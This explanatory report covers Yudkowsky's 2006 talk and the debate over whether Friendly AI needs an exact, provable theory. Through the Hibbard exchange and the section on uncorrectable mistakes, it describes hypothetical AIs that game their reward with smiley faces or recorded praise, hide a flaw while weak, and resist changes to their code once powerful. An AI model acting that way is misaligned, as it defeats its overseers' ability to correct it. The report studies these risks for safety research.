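# Yudkowsky's 2006 talk "AI as a Precise Art" and the case for an exact theory of Friendly AI

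## What was the 2006 talk, and whom was it addressed to?

"AI as a Precise Art" is a talk that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, gave in May 2006 at the first workshop on artificial general intelligence, just outside Washington. No transcript, slides or recording of the talk has surfaced, so this report takes its argument from his writings of the period. In them, he argued that people who want an advanced AI to be safe must first understand its design exactly, rather than count on good behaviour emerging from a complicated enough system or tinker until it appears.

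Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to handle the full range of problems that humans can. Yudkowsky and many of his listeners wanted to build one, but he differed from them on how much a builder has to know before starting.

### The workshop

The workshop took place on 20 and 21 May. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists the location as Washington (*AGI 2006*), while *Seminal Singularity and AGI events* (LaBlogga, 2006), a blog post from the second day, puts it in North Bethesda, a Maryland suburb. The host was the Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute (AGIRI), a nonprofit directed by Bruce Klein, who did most of the organising. Ben Goertzel, who designed an AGI system named Novamente, worked with him, and the computer scientist Pei Wang helped put together the scientific programme. Around forty researchers came, according to Wang's online introduction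 to the field, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007).

Goertzel explained the meeting's purpose in his preface to the proceedings, which Goertzel and Wang (2007) edited as *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*. Nobody had yet written a program with even roughly human-level general intelligence, but he thought researchers now had the tools to think about one in detail and make serious attempts at designing it. The meeting let them compare their designs. Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis suggested in his talk that his architecture could serve as a common framework for comparing the others. Goertzel later wrote a list of questions based on that suggestion, and four designers, including himself and Franklin, answered them for the book.

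In 2006 a meeting on artificial general intelligence (AGI) was unusual. Most AI researchers worked on what Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, called "narrow AI": programs that each do one task, such as playing chess, diagnosing illness or proving theorems. General intelligence had been the field's original aim. Wang dates the retreat from it to the 1970s and 1980s and attributes it partly to the difficulty of the problem. Many researchers also assumed that separate work on abilities such as vision or planning would add up to a whole mind. Pennachin and Goertzel thought this was much less true than people believed, because the best way to build one ability alone is often a poor way to build it as part of an integrated system. They also complained that colleagues treated AGI as impossible, like a perpetual motion machine, when no known science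 rules it out. They called it "merely an engineering problem", though a very hard one.

Goertzel (2007) estimated that perhaps 50 of the 2,000 people at an AI conference would now want to talk about human-level intelligence. He counted this as progress, since five years earlier the mainstream conferences had no sessions on it. He described the workshop as probably "the first large scale collision between academic AI guys and radical futurists". He named Franklin and Sam Adams of IBM among the academic and industrial researchers, and among the futurists Yudkowsky and Hugo de Garis, who wanted to evolve artificial brains. He thought the gap between the camps was small, and that many of the academics cared more about superhuman AI than they liked to admit at work. Goertzel was an organiser with a field to promote, so he may have understated the gap.

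LaBlogga was less pleased with both the workshop and the Singularity Summit at Stanford a week earlier, which a press release (Yudkowsky 2006, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*) had announced as a joint event of the university's Symbolic Systems Program and Yudkowsky's institute. LaBlogga wrote that the speakers worked in isolation, lacked a common vocabulary, and suffered from a "theoretician's anti-action bias". The suggested remedy was open-source collaboration and a technology roadmap. So at least one observer thought, contrary to Yudkowsky's thesis, that the movement already had too much theory and too little building.

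### How people hoped to reach AGI

The oldest approach was to enter the knowledge by hand. Since the mid-1980s, Doug Lenat's Cyc project had employed trained staff to type common-sense facts into a database in a logical language, in the hope that a machine with enough of them could reason about everyday life. Pennachin and Goertzel thought the database might one day be useful to an AGI but covered only a small part of what a mind needs. None of the workshop's printed papers used this approach.

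Several speakers favoured integrated architectures, in which the designer first plans a whole mind and then fills in its parts. Franklin's LIDA had modules for perception, several kinds of memory, deliberation and choosing actions. These worked together in a short repeating cycle, and longer thoughts took many cycles. Goertzel's Novamente combined a logic for uncertain reasoning with evolutionary learning and a scheme for allocating attention. An experiment in *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* gives a sense of how far this work had got. Goertzel's team taught Novamente to play "fetch" in a simulated world by giving it partial rewards as it came closer to the right behaviour. They used only the logic component and some simple pattern-finding.

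Wang's NARS instead started from a single technique. It was a reasoning system that learned from experience, designed on the assumption that its knowledge and computing resources would always be insufficient. Wang planned to extend its formal model in stages.

Other researchers relied on evolutionary search, in which a program generates many candidate solutions, scores each one, keeps and varies the best, and repeats. Moshe Looks proposed a method of this kind for evolving programs. De Garis used a reprogrammable chip to speed up the evolution of small neural networks, and hoped to wire tens of thousands of them into an artificial brain. Evolutionary search is attractive because the designer only needs a way to score results and can leave the solution to the search. For the same reason, the designer may end up with a part that scores well without knowing why it works.

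The field also had one exact theory of a sort in Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that chooses its actions to maximise reward in an unknown environment. AIXI is uncomputable, so researchers in this line looked for weaker versions that a computer could run.

Emergence, in which a whole system shows behaviour that its builders did not design into the parts, also had supporters at the workshop. Goertzel expected structures such as a self to arise from Novamente's dynamics once the pieces were working together. Richard Loosemore went further and argued that the behaviour of a complex system often cannot be derived from the rules that govern its parts, and that an intelligent system is probably complex in this sense. He concluded that AI researchers should find out by systematic experiment which local mechanisms produce which overall behaviour. If he was right, the kind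 of understanding that Yudkowsky asked for might be impossible to achieve.

Pennachin and Goertzel acknowledged that none of these routes had led to AGI, and added that the designs contradicted one another so much that many of the designers had to be badly wrong. Such disagreement is normal in a young science, where a wrong design wastes some years of its author's work, but Yudkowsky thought that in this field a wrong design could kill everyone. The workshop closed with a panel on responsible AGI, which gave Yudkowsky his only place in the printed proceedings. According to Wang's list of its contents, the organisers' introduction to the volume put "AGI is dangerous" last among eight common doubts for the researchers to answer, after the charges that AGI is hype and that research on it is fruitless.

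### The Singularity Institute and "Friendly AI"

Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit he had co-founded in 2000, and had no university affiliation. The institute was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Futurists used "Singularity" to mean the point at which smarter-than-human minds arrive and take over the course of progress.

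At first, the institute aimed to bring about the Singularity sooner. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky laid out a sequence of technologies leading up to it and gave the institute the central administrative role. The programme of an April 2001 Foresight Institute meeting lists him as the organiser of a gathering for "people who would like to make the Singularity happen sooner".

Two months later the institute published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), his near-book-length study of how to make such an AI benevolent. It defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition covers what the AI does and leaves open how it works inside, so a Friendly AI need not have a copy of the human instinct for friendship. Most of the difficulty comes from the definition's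 also covering every AI beyond that threshold, however far beyond.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI might pass the human level quickly because its circuits are faster than neurons, it can add hardware, and it can improve itself through self-modification, which means rewriting its own program, including the part that does the rewriting. He concluded that a safety measure will fail in the long run if it works only while the AI is fairly stupid or believes something false, and that a careful designer should assume nobody will be able to hold the AI back by force. Safety then depends on what the AI is trying to do and whether it will still be trying to do it after many rewrites. An AI has goal stability if its goals stay the same through its self-modifications. The Singularity Institute later included goal stability in the definition of Friendly AI, which it described as AI with benevolent motivations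 "reliably stable under self-improvement".

An AI with stable goals can still change its opinions. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller there would keep the aim of preventing accidents and send cars to whichever side the evidence favoured, switching if the evidence changed. He also wanted an ideal Friendly AI to act well even if one programmer had described the right action wrongly, and a "truly perfect" one to do so even if all of them had. Such an AI would have to correct its programmers' wording while keeping what they meant, and it is much less clear than in the traffic example what exactly must stay the same.

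Yudkowsky already wished for certainty in the 2001 study. Perfect software, he wrote, is perfectly reliable, and its designers know that it is, for reasons they can easily explain to people who do not program. At the time this was an exercise in which he asked readers to picture perfection before they considered compromises, and in the same passage he wanted the software to fit in twenty lines of code. Goertzel, who would host the workshop, called the study "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years" in an endorsement printed at the front, though he later objected to the demand for proof.

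### How Yudkowsky came to put theory first

A few years earlier, Yudkowsky had not thought that a superintelligent AI needed to be made safe. In December 1998, on a mailing list, Yudkowsky (1998) told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that if something is objectively the moral thing to do, "we can rely on the Post-Singularity Entities" to follow the same reasoning. Bostrom answered that some very intelligent humans are very wicked, and that he saw no reason why wickedness should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. The disagreement mattered in practice because, if enough intelligence brings morality with it, a builder can go as fast as possible without working out how to make the AI moral.

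Yudkowsky later wrote in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* that in 2000 he began to spend all his working time on how to give an AI a morality, but did not slow his plans. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) describes the break that came in late 2002, when he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and asked what they would have done. He concluded that, to the extent that they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have killed him and everyone else.

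By 2001, Yudkowsky had already accepted that an AI might turn out unfriendly, and he had worked out careful arguments for going ahead despite the real risk of a basic mistake. He now saw that good reasons for taking a risk do not reduce it. He compared his position to that of someone about to step on ground that may hold a landmine. Clever arguments for taking the step do not remove the mine, and the walker cannot work out how bad his ignorance is without the knowledge he lacks. Yudkowsky wrote that the only policy that could have saved him was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

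A builder who follows that rule stops building and works on theory. Yudkowsky thought few of his colleagues could bring themselves to do this, because people in the field gave credit for writing code, or at least for being ready to write it once they had funding. They had no place for someone who meant to build an AGI, admitted that he could not yet do so, and was trying to find out what he was missing. He imagined them saying to such a person, "then who are you and what are you doing at our conference?" The essay doesn't name a conference, but the description fits his own position in May 2006, among people who had systems to show.

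All this is Yudkowsky's own account, written six years after the event and two years after the talk, as a lesson in a series of essays on how to change one's mind. Documents from the time support the beginning of the account and, to some extent, the end, but the date of the turn and the reasons for it are known only from him. The 1998 exchange shows that he trusted superintelligence to be good, and the 2001 programme shows that he wanted it soon. In 2002 he wrote a chapter on the design of general intelligence for a book that Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing. While the book was still due out in late 2006, he disowned the chapter's theory as a basis for building AI, in a list of his older essays. The editors meanwhile introduced him to readers as one of the field's designers, with "a maverick cognitive science theory" of his own.

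The landmine rule has a gap, which Shane Legg pointed out at once in the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Legg, who had contributed a chapter on definitions of intelligence to the workshop volume and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, made two objections. The first was that someone who tries to solve friendliness without a concrete AGI design will probably miss important things. The second was that solving it will probably take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a person who waits for the solution will not be first. Waiting is safe only if nobody else is trying to build AGI. Another commenter replied that there is no point in building it sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome. Yudkowsky rejected the division of labour that Legg's first objection assumed. He held that friendliness is not a separate module that one could finish before or after the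 AI, because working on it means working on AGI with most of the possible designs ruled out as unstable.

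## Why did Yudkowsky think Friendly AI needed an exact theory?

The panel on responsible AGI takes up only seven pages of the proceedings, and dblp lists five panellists besides Yudkowsky. A much fuller source for his reasons is Yudkowsky (2006), *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he was writing at the time for a book on global catastrophes. In it he mentions looking for earlier literature as of January 2006, and a draft was online by 6 June, about two weeks after the workshop. He therefore probably had most of these arguments when he gave the talk, but it is unknown which ones he used there.

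Yudkowsky wanted an exact theory, meaning an understanding of a design good enough to show in advance, by proof or an equally rigorous argument, that the design will do what its builders intend.

### Choosing a design one can understand

Yudkowsky thought the greatest danger of AI was that people conclude too early that they understand it. He remarked that building a star from hydrogen is also hard, but astronomers don't have a bad reputation for failing to do it because they never promised to. He worried about builders who are wrongly sure they can make an AI friendly, since builders who know they can't are able to stop before anyone is killed.

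Yudkowsky thought this false confidence came from the way people predict one another, which is by imagining themselves in the other's place. This works because human brains are so alike, but people also do it with things that are nothing like them. He cited an experiment by Barrett and Keil, whose subjects firmly believed that God can attend to many things at once. Yet when they retold stories about God saving people from drowning, they described him doing one thing after another. Another group heard the same stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp and made the same mistake, though less strongly. Yudkowsky added that biologists before the 1960s often expected natural selection to produce the results a kind person would choose, and found elaborate reasons why it should. He expected AI builders to rationalize in the same way that their programs would be nice.

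If intuition is no guide, builders could analyse the program instead, but Rice's theorem of 1953 implies that no general procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it computes a given function, even one as simple as multiplication. Engineers can still make chips that multiply reliably, because they choose a design they understand and do not have to judge arbitrary chips. Yudkowsky wanted AI builders to do the same. He thought they should look for one particular design that they could justifiably call friendly, rather than ask whether AIs in general would be friendly.

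Yudkowsky's standard is less demanding than the word "exact" suggests. A civil engineer can certify a bridge for 30-ton vehicles without knowing the precise load at which it would collapse. The engineer only has to show that the bridge holds at least 30 tons, although a rigorous argument for even that may take much of the same theory as calculating the precise load. The builder of an AI also doesn't have to foresee everything it does. If a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city, the visitor can't predict the turns but can predict where the car will end up. Yudkowsky wanted that kind of knowledge about an AI's goals.

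He used alchemists as his example of the lower standard. They expected a series of reagents to turn lead into gold, but could not say how much lead would make how much gold, or why the same steps should not turn gold into lead. He thought some early neural-network researchers were in a similar position when they expected a trained network to be "intelligent". He had the same complaint about emergence. In his 2007 essay *The Futility of Emergence*, he argued that the word names a result without explaining it. Someone who expects kindness to emerge from a rich enough architecture has no mechanism in mind that would favour kindness over indifference.

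Yudkowsky feared that researchers might create intelligence without understanding it, by piling up algorithms until the combination was intelligent. Natural selection had produced human intelligence in a similar way, by keeping whatever chance mutations worked. Faster computers would make the researchers' approach easier, but he saw no reason why they would make the resulting AI friendlier.

The comparison with chips and bridges assumes that some design for general intelligence can be understood in this way. Loosemore's argument about complex systems gives a reason to doubt this. Rice's theorem doesn't settle the disagreement, because it leaves builders free to choose an understandable design if one exists. In 2006 nobody had such a design for general intelligence, and evolution, the only process known to have produced general intelligence, did so without understanding it. Loosemore's remedy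 was systematic experiment, and whether that would work depends largely on how much builders can learn about an AI's goals from experiments.

### Passing the test for the wrong reason

Yudkowsky's favourite warning about tests was a story about army researchers who wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, then trained the network on half of each set. It classified the other half perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The story also appears in his essays, collected on the website Read the Sequences.

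The story may be apocryphal. Yudkowsky admitted in a footnote that he could find no first-hand report. *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an email from the computer scientist Ed Fredkin, who believed he was the source of the story. He recalled hearing someone in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, present a network that could detect tanks in a picture. Afterwards he pointed out that one picture showed a sunny day and the other a cloudy one. In Fredkin's version, the sunny picture is the one with the tanks, and the idea that the network confused tanks with weather is a suggestion from the audience.

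The argument rests on counting, so it holds even without the anecdote. There are 512 possible pictures made of nine squares that are each black or white. If a trainer labels 15 of them as good or bad, the other 497 can be labelled in 2^497 ways, a number of 150 digits. Each of these ways corresponds to a different rule that agrees perfectly with the trainer's labels. The rule a program learns depends on how it learns as well as on the examples, so a builder who does not understand the learning process cannot tell from high scores alone which rule the program has learned. Holding back some pictures for a test, as the army researchers did, eliminates many wrong rules, but not one that goes wrong only in circumstances that neither the training nor the test included.

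In the chapter, Yudkowsky applied this to a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In 2001 Hibbard had suggested giving superintelligent machines an innate love of humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and builders would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their source of reward. Yudkowsky asked whether the trained recogniser would also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If it did, a powerful enough AI might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

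Hibbard objected, and he and Yudkowsky argued on public mailing lists through the first half of June 2006. Hibbard wrote that a superintelligence would read human expressions better than any human and would certainly not be fooled by a smiley. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that the error looks foolish only to someone who already knows what the programmers wanted. He argued that a network the size of a galaxy, trained on the army's photographs, would have made the same mistake. He added that because "The AI *is* the code," it would not look over its code and hand it back if the code did the wrong thing.

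Six days later Yudkowsky gave an example. An AI learns from three smiles, marked as good, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, marked as bad. Once it is superintelligent, it meets eighteen new things, including two human smiles, three smiley faces, and some galaxies and nanofactories. It may mark only the two human smiles as good, or the smiley faces as well, since both rules fit everything it learned. Yudkowsky agreed that telling a smiley face from a smile is trivial, because the pictures differ. But putting them in different classes takes information that is not in the pictures, and the builder must somehow have given the AI that information beforehand.

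Hibbard had meanwhile changed his proposal in a 2004 paper. He no longer hard-wired the recogniser but let it keep learning, with agreement from humans as its reward, while a second set of processes learned which behaviour made people happy. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, because an AI rewarded for signs of agreement might build tiny molecular speakers that played "Yes! Good job!"

On 15 June 2006, in *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard answered that people depend on shared classifications all the time, and that hardly anyone disagrees about what counts as a human. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn that consensus if it were rewarded for classifying things as humans do. He also complained that Yudkowsky kept attacking neural networks, which Hibbard had never proposed. He saw reinforcement learning, in which a system comes to repeat whatever earns it reward, as a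 way of stating a problem that many algorithms might solve, including some still unknown. In his published response, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called the smiley scenario contradictory because it needs an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. A later article, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, describes this reaction as the majority opinion among laypeople.

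Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about contradiction. An AI can know what humans mean by "happy" and still pursue whatever it is rewarded for, so knowing the consensus does not give the AI a motive to follow it. Hibbard's condition, that the reward should be agreement with humans, assumes that the builders have managed to reward real agreement and not some sign of it. But Yudkowsky claimed too much when he said in his first message that Hibbard's proposal would destroy the world. His example shows only a danger, which is the word he used in his second message. Many bad rules fit the examples, but this does not show that a learning program is likely to settle on one of them. To show that, he would have needed to explain how the program chooses among rules.

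Yudkowsky thought the vagueness of proposals like Hibbard's was part of the problem. When a design has no mathematical detail, its author can answer any criticism by saying that the algorithm he has in mind will not behave that way. Yudkowsky wrote that only Hutter's AIXI was rigorous enough to rule out this reply. He would have liked to use it as his example, but it took too long to explain. Exactness was therefore useful even before anyone proved anything, because it let critics find out that a design was wrong.

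### When mistakes cannot be corrected

Engineers in most fields can live with faulty tests because they can repair what goes wrong. Yudkowsky argued that they might not get the chance with a powerful AI, because the fault could stay hidden until the AI was too powerful to correct. While the AI is weaker than its programmers, it can earn its reward only by making people smile, so nobody notices the fault or trains it away. Once it can make trillions of smileys, the reward far outweighs the programmers' disapproval. The AI may then also resist changes to its code, and if it is smarter than the programmers, it will probably succeed.

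How serious this is depends on how quickly the AI passes from one stage to the other. Yudkowsky thought it might happen very quickly, and compared self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Physicists added uranium and graphite slowly, layer by layer, until each fission caused on average slightly more than one other and the reaction sustained itself. Similarly, he wrote, it matters enormously whether one self-improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements or to 1.0006. At 0.9994, the series dies out after an average of about 1,700 improvements, while at 1.0006 the expected number has no limit. The comparison makes a sudden jump conceivable, but it gives no reason to think that improvements to a mind multiply at a constant rate, as neutrons in a reactor roughly do. Improvements might become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

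Yudkowsky gave three reasons for assuming that arbitrarily large jumps could happen: the assumption was cautious, he thought it was probably true, and it discouraged people from proposing to build AI without really understanding it. The third is a reason to want others to believe in sudden jumps, not evidence for them. Caution is a better reason, because a builder who prepares for a sudden jump and gets a slow climb has wasted effort, while one who expects a slow climb and gets a sudden jump may have no second attempt. But if the climb is slow, people have more time to notice a fault while they can still correct it, which weakens the case for having the whole theory in advance.

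### Small risks over many changes

People often told Yudkowsky that Friendly AI was impossible, because a powerful AI could rewrite its own code and remove any constraint. He replied that being able to do something is different from wanting to. He would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he now prefers that people not die. An AI that cares about people has a similar reason to keep caring about them when it rewrites itself. It could still make a mistake in a rewrite, and a self-improving AI might rewrite itself a great many times.

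If each change independently has the same chance *p* of damaging the AI's goals, the goals survive *n* changes with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. This probability falls towards zero as *n* grows, however small *p* is. The figures in the table are only illustrative, since nobody has measured *p*.

| Chance of goal damage per change | Goals intact after 1,000 changes | Goals intact after 10,000 changes |
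|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (one in a thousand) | about 37% | about 0.005% |
| 0.01% (one in ten thousand) | about 90% | about 37% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | about 99.9% | about 99% |

In a later explanation of the argument, Yudkowsky used the figure of a billion modifications. To keep the AI's goals intact through that many with 99% probability, the risk of failure per modification would have to be about one in a hundred billion. Ordinary testing cannot confirm a risk that low, because a tester would have to watch about a hundred billion modifications to see one failure. That much reliability has to come from an argument about how the modifications work.

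Yudkowsky used the verification of computer chips as his model. A manufacturer cannot patch a chip with 155 million transistors after selling it, so engineers prove parts of the design correct beforehand. People working alone would miss an error somewhere in a proof of ten billion steps. Theorem-proving programs of the time could not do the work alone either, because the number of possible next steps grows too quickly. The engineers therefore choose the intermediate results to aim for, a complicated program fills in the steps between them, and a simple program checks every step. This makes a formal proof of ten billion steps as reliable as one of ten steps. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might combine both abilities, inventing large changes to itself and verifying them with extreme reliability. He offered this as one way its goals might stay stable, but did not develop the idea in detail.

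A proof helps because the risks from each change are then no longer independent. If the AI adopts only changes that pass the same proof checker, ten thousand changes mostly share one risk, which is that the checker or the statement it checks is wrong. If that risk is 0.1%, it stays at 0.1% after any number of changes.

There are also ways other than proof to break the assumption. A second safeguard that catches 999 of every 1,000 harmful changes would cut the risk per change from one in a thousand to one in a million, giving a 99% chance of surviving 10,000 changes. It would have to catch them before they take effect, because an AI with damaged goals may no longer want those goals repaired. The risk may also shrink as the AI becomes a better programmer. If it starts at 0.1% and halves with each change, the total risk never exceeds 0.2%.

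Probability theory can also limit the risk when damage is gradual. Suppose that a number which is never negative measures how far the AI's goals have drifted, and that no change is expected to increase it on average. If the number starts at 1, the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however many changes follow. Showing that the AI's changes have this property would take a good deal of theory, but the theory could be statistical and would not have to prove each change harmless. The compounding argument is therefore strong against a builder who accepts a small new risk with every rewrite and cannot catch errors, but it does not show that formal proof is the only remedy.

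Chip engineers also start with an exact statement of what the chip is meant to do, and the builders of a Friendly AI have no such statement for their system. Yudkowsky distinguished technical failure, in which the code does not work as its programmers think, from philosophical failure, in which the code works perfectly but they were trying to build the wrong thing. A proof about the code protects only against technical failure. Yudkowsky did not claim to have the missing statement. In June 2006, Hibbard supposed that Yudkowsky must still stand by parts of *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky answered that he could not think of a positive proposal in it that he would call correct, except perhaps a section that rederived a standard result. He thought some of its criticisms of other methods still held, since "It is far easier to say what is wrong than what is right."

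## Can an AI be proved friendly?

Nobody can predict in detail what a mind cleverer than their own will do, yet proving that an AI will act well seems to require such a prediction. In "Knowability of FAI" (2006), a draft on the wiki of his mailing list, SL4, Yudkowsky argued that people can know what a system aims at without knowing its actions, as with the drive to the airport. ("FAI" stands for Friendly AI.) The programmers of a chess computer can't say where it will move next, but they expect it to win. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped to found, explains why they can't predict the moves. Anyone who could predict exactly where IBM's Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves.

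The programmers know Deep Blue's aim from its code, which searches ahead and picks the move that leads to the best-scored positions. They base their belief that it will succeed on how well it has played. Deep Blue lost its 1996 match against Garry Kasparov, and an improved version beat him in 1997, but the program was trying to win both times. A proof of friendliness might likewise be about what an AI is trying to do or about what it will achieve, and much of the argument over whether such a proof is possible depended on this difference.

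*Technical definitions of FAI*, a January 2005 post on SL4, was about the AI's aims. It set researchers the task of finding invariants (properties that stay true through every change) that a self-improving AI could provably keep, and then designing an AI that proves it keeps a given invariant. The post also called for the AI to examine the whole process that had led to its creation and report anything a human would call a mistake.

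### Legg's argument

On 15 September 2006, four months after the workshop, Shane Legg published "Unprovability of Friendly AI" on his blog. According to Hibbard, in *Open Source AI*, Legg offered a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. A commenter on Artir's 2016 blog post *On the possible futility of friendly AI research* paraphrased the reasoning as saying that a proof that an AI is both powerful and safe would also prove that it is powerful, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents. (Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable.) The argument therefore applies to friendliness only if "friendly" means that the AI actually makes people better off, since an AI that has the goal of curing diseases but can't achieve it is not friendly in that sense.

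Artir reported that Legg's sketch turned out not to be solid. But Legg also published a separate theorem that year which shows how such an obstacle can arise. Legg (2006), in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, studied programs that learn to predict the next bit of a sequence of zeros and ones. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Take any prediction program and construct a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of the program's prediction. The program never learns this sequence. Yet the sequence is hardly more complex than the program, because a copy of the program plus an instruction to flip its answers will generate it.
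2. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* bits must therefore have a complexity of about *n* bits or more itself. (The complexity of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it.)
3. Suppose that a fixed set of axioms allowed a proof that some particular predictor has this power. A short program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one with such a conclusion, and print the predictor. It would need only the axioms and the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write down.
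4. If *n* is large enough, this search program is far shorter than *n* bits, yet it prints something that no program so short can produce. This is a contradiction, so above some value of *n* no such proof exists, although the predictors do.

The theorem rules out proofs that a system will succeed in every environment up to a high level of complexity, but it doesn't rule out more modest proofs. Builders could also prove, as the commenter under Artir's post suggested, that if their AI is powerful, then it is safe.

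Yudkowsky replied to Legg that he was not trying to prove what an AI would achieve in the world, only that it would keep its friendly intentions. He gave the same answer to Goertzel, by then a colleague at the institute, in a comment under Goertzel's *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI* (2010). The proof would be about the AI's thinking, which takes place in the "highly deterministic environment of a CPU". One would try to prove that the AI will try to maximise a certain goal function given its beliefs, and that "it will provably preserve this entire property (including this clause) as it self-modifies". The words in brackets matter. Without them, an AI could give its successor the right goal but drop the requirement to pass it on, and the next successor might want anything. (An AI that tries to prove this about a successor with the same rules of proof runs into Löb's theorem, which later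 occupied MIRI.)

This reply answers Legg's argument, because a proof about what an AI is trying to do doesn't have to show that it will succeed. Hibbard objected that intentions have to exist in some physical machine, so proving that they will last requires proving that the AI can keep part of the physical world in a certain state. Such a proof is impossible if nobody can prove what an AI will achieve physically.

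Hibbard is right that a proof about a program assumes a machine that runs the program correctly. But a chip that works achieves far less than an AI that succeeds in every complex environment, and Legg's theorem gives no reason to think we can't prove that a chip works from ordinary assumptions about its parts. Engineers can also make hardware errors very rare. If a processor makes a particular error once in a million runs, and three processors vote on each result, a majority will make that error about three times in a trillion runs, provided that their errors are independent. They would not be independent if all three processors shared a design flaw. The assumption that the hardware works also becomes more doubtful once the AI designs its own.

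### From intentions to outcomes

Goertzel accepted Yudkowsky's correction and rewrote his post to distinguish an "internally" Friendly AI from a "physically" Friendly one. He worried less about proving internal Friendliness than about connecting it with physical Friendliness. His extreme example was a race of aliens who destroy any planet that produces a being with an IQ above 1,000. An AI with provably good intentions could still lead them to destroy the Earth. A more ordinary case is an AI that wants people to be healthy and wrongly believes that a poisonous drug is safe. It would harm people while still satisfying Yudkowsky's property, which covers only what the AI tries to do given its beliefs.

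A proof of physical friendliness would have to start from the current understanding of physics. Goertzel compared it to a proof from the 1800s that nuclear weapons are impossible, which might have followed correctly from the physics of the day.

*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) names three obstacles to a provably Friendly AI. First, several branches of mathematics would probably have to advance dramatically. Second, the proof might depend on the AI's surroundings. It would then need a formal description of them, and physics still has no complete and consistent theory. Third, someone would have to define friendliness formally, and moral philosophers have struggled for centuries to formalise human morality.

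In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as the definition, meaning roughly what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Goertzel and Pitt illustrated it with the example of Bob Jones, who often wants to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to be nonviolent. Extrapolation would leave out his wish to kill Martians. They objected that a programmer could turn this idea into code in many ways and would have to choose among them by subtle personal judgement. They also saw no strong reason to expect that people's extrapolated wishes would agree.

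Goertzel had proposed coherent aggregated volition instead, a compact and consistent set of values close to those that humanity already holds. It would leave out killing Martians because few people want to do that. He and Pitt later proposed "blended" volition, which people would work out through long discussions with their opponents rather than leave to a program. None of these proposals included a formula that anyone could prove things about.

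Yudkowsky's restriction to intentions avoids most of the difficulty posed by the AI's surroundings, but it doesn't define friendliness. In principle, one could prove that an AI will keep a goal without knowing whether the goal is good. Goertzel used this distinction in "Chinese Parent Theorem"? (2010) to sketch a design for a "provably steadfast" AGI, which would keep its initial goals even after becoming incomprehensible to its creators. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, a later document from Yudkowsky's institute, also lists reliable pursuit of goals and formal specification of beneficial goals as separate challenges.

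### Improving the odds

Goertzel saw no need to wait for a proof, because he doubted the claim that an AI without one would probably be a disaster. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010), he complained that he had never seen a clear argument for this claim and had to construct one himself. He wanted AGI whose benefits were statistically predictable under reasonable assumptions about the world.

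Goertzel's 2010 post modeled the problem as a dynamical system. At each step, the next states of the AI and its environment both depend on the present states of the two. People want the environment to score highly on some goal *G* while the system obeys some constraints *C*. This problem is uncomputable in general, so Goertzel proposed looking for AIs for which it is manageable and giving the AI part of the job. His "Simple Optimization Machine" would pursue *G* within the constraints and also try to keep its success at doing so simple to estimate. Its designers could require that well-educated humans be able to follow the estimate. But they would still need to define *G* and *C*, and to decide how much of *G* the machine should give up to be predictable.

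Goertzel and Pitt's nine suggestions were more practical, and many drew on OpenCog, their open-source AGI project. They intended human players to teach OpenCog characters in a game world by rewarding and reproaching them, and by letting them watch how people treat one another. The AI would have a few stable top goals from which it derived the rest. It would improve itself slowly at first, in consultation with people, and would belong to a community of AIs able to correct a member that went wrong. Goertzel and Pitt also advised building advanced AGI soon, before computing infrastructure became good enough for less ethical developers to build it quickly by brute force.

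They admitted that nobody could estimate how much all this would help, that an explicit goal system does not guarantee that the AI will pursue those goals, and that the community would be powerless against a member that suddenly became far more intelligent than the others. The teaching has the same weakness as the tank detector, because good behaviour in the game world is consistent with many rules that would lead to different results elsewhere. Builders could still learn things from early systems that they would miss if they relied on theory alone.

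### Being overtaken

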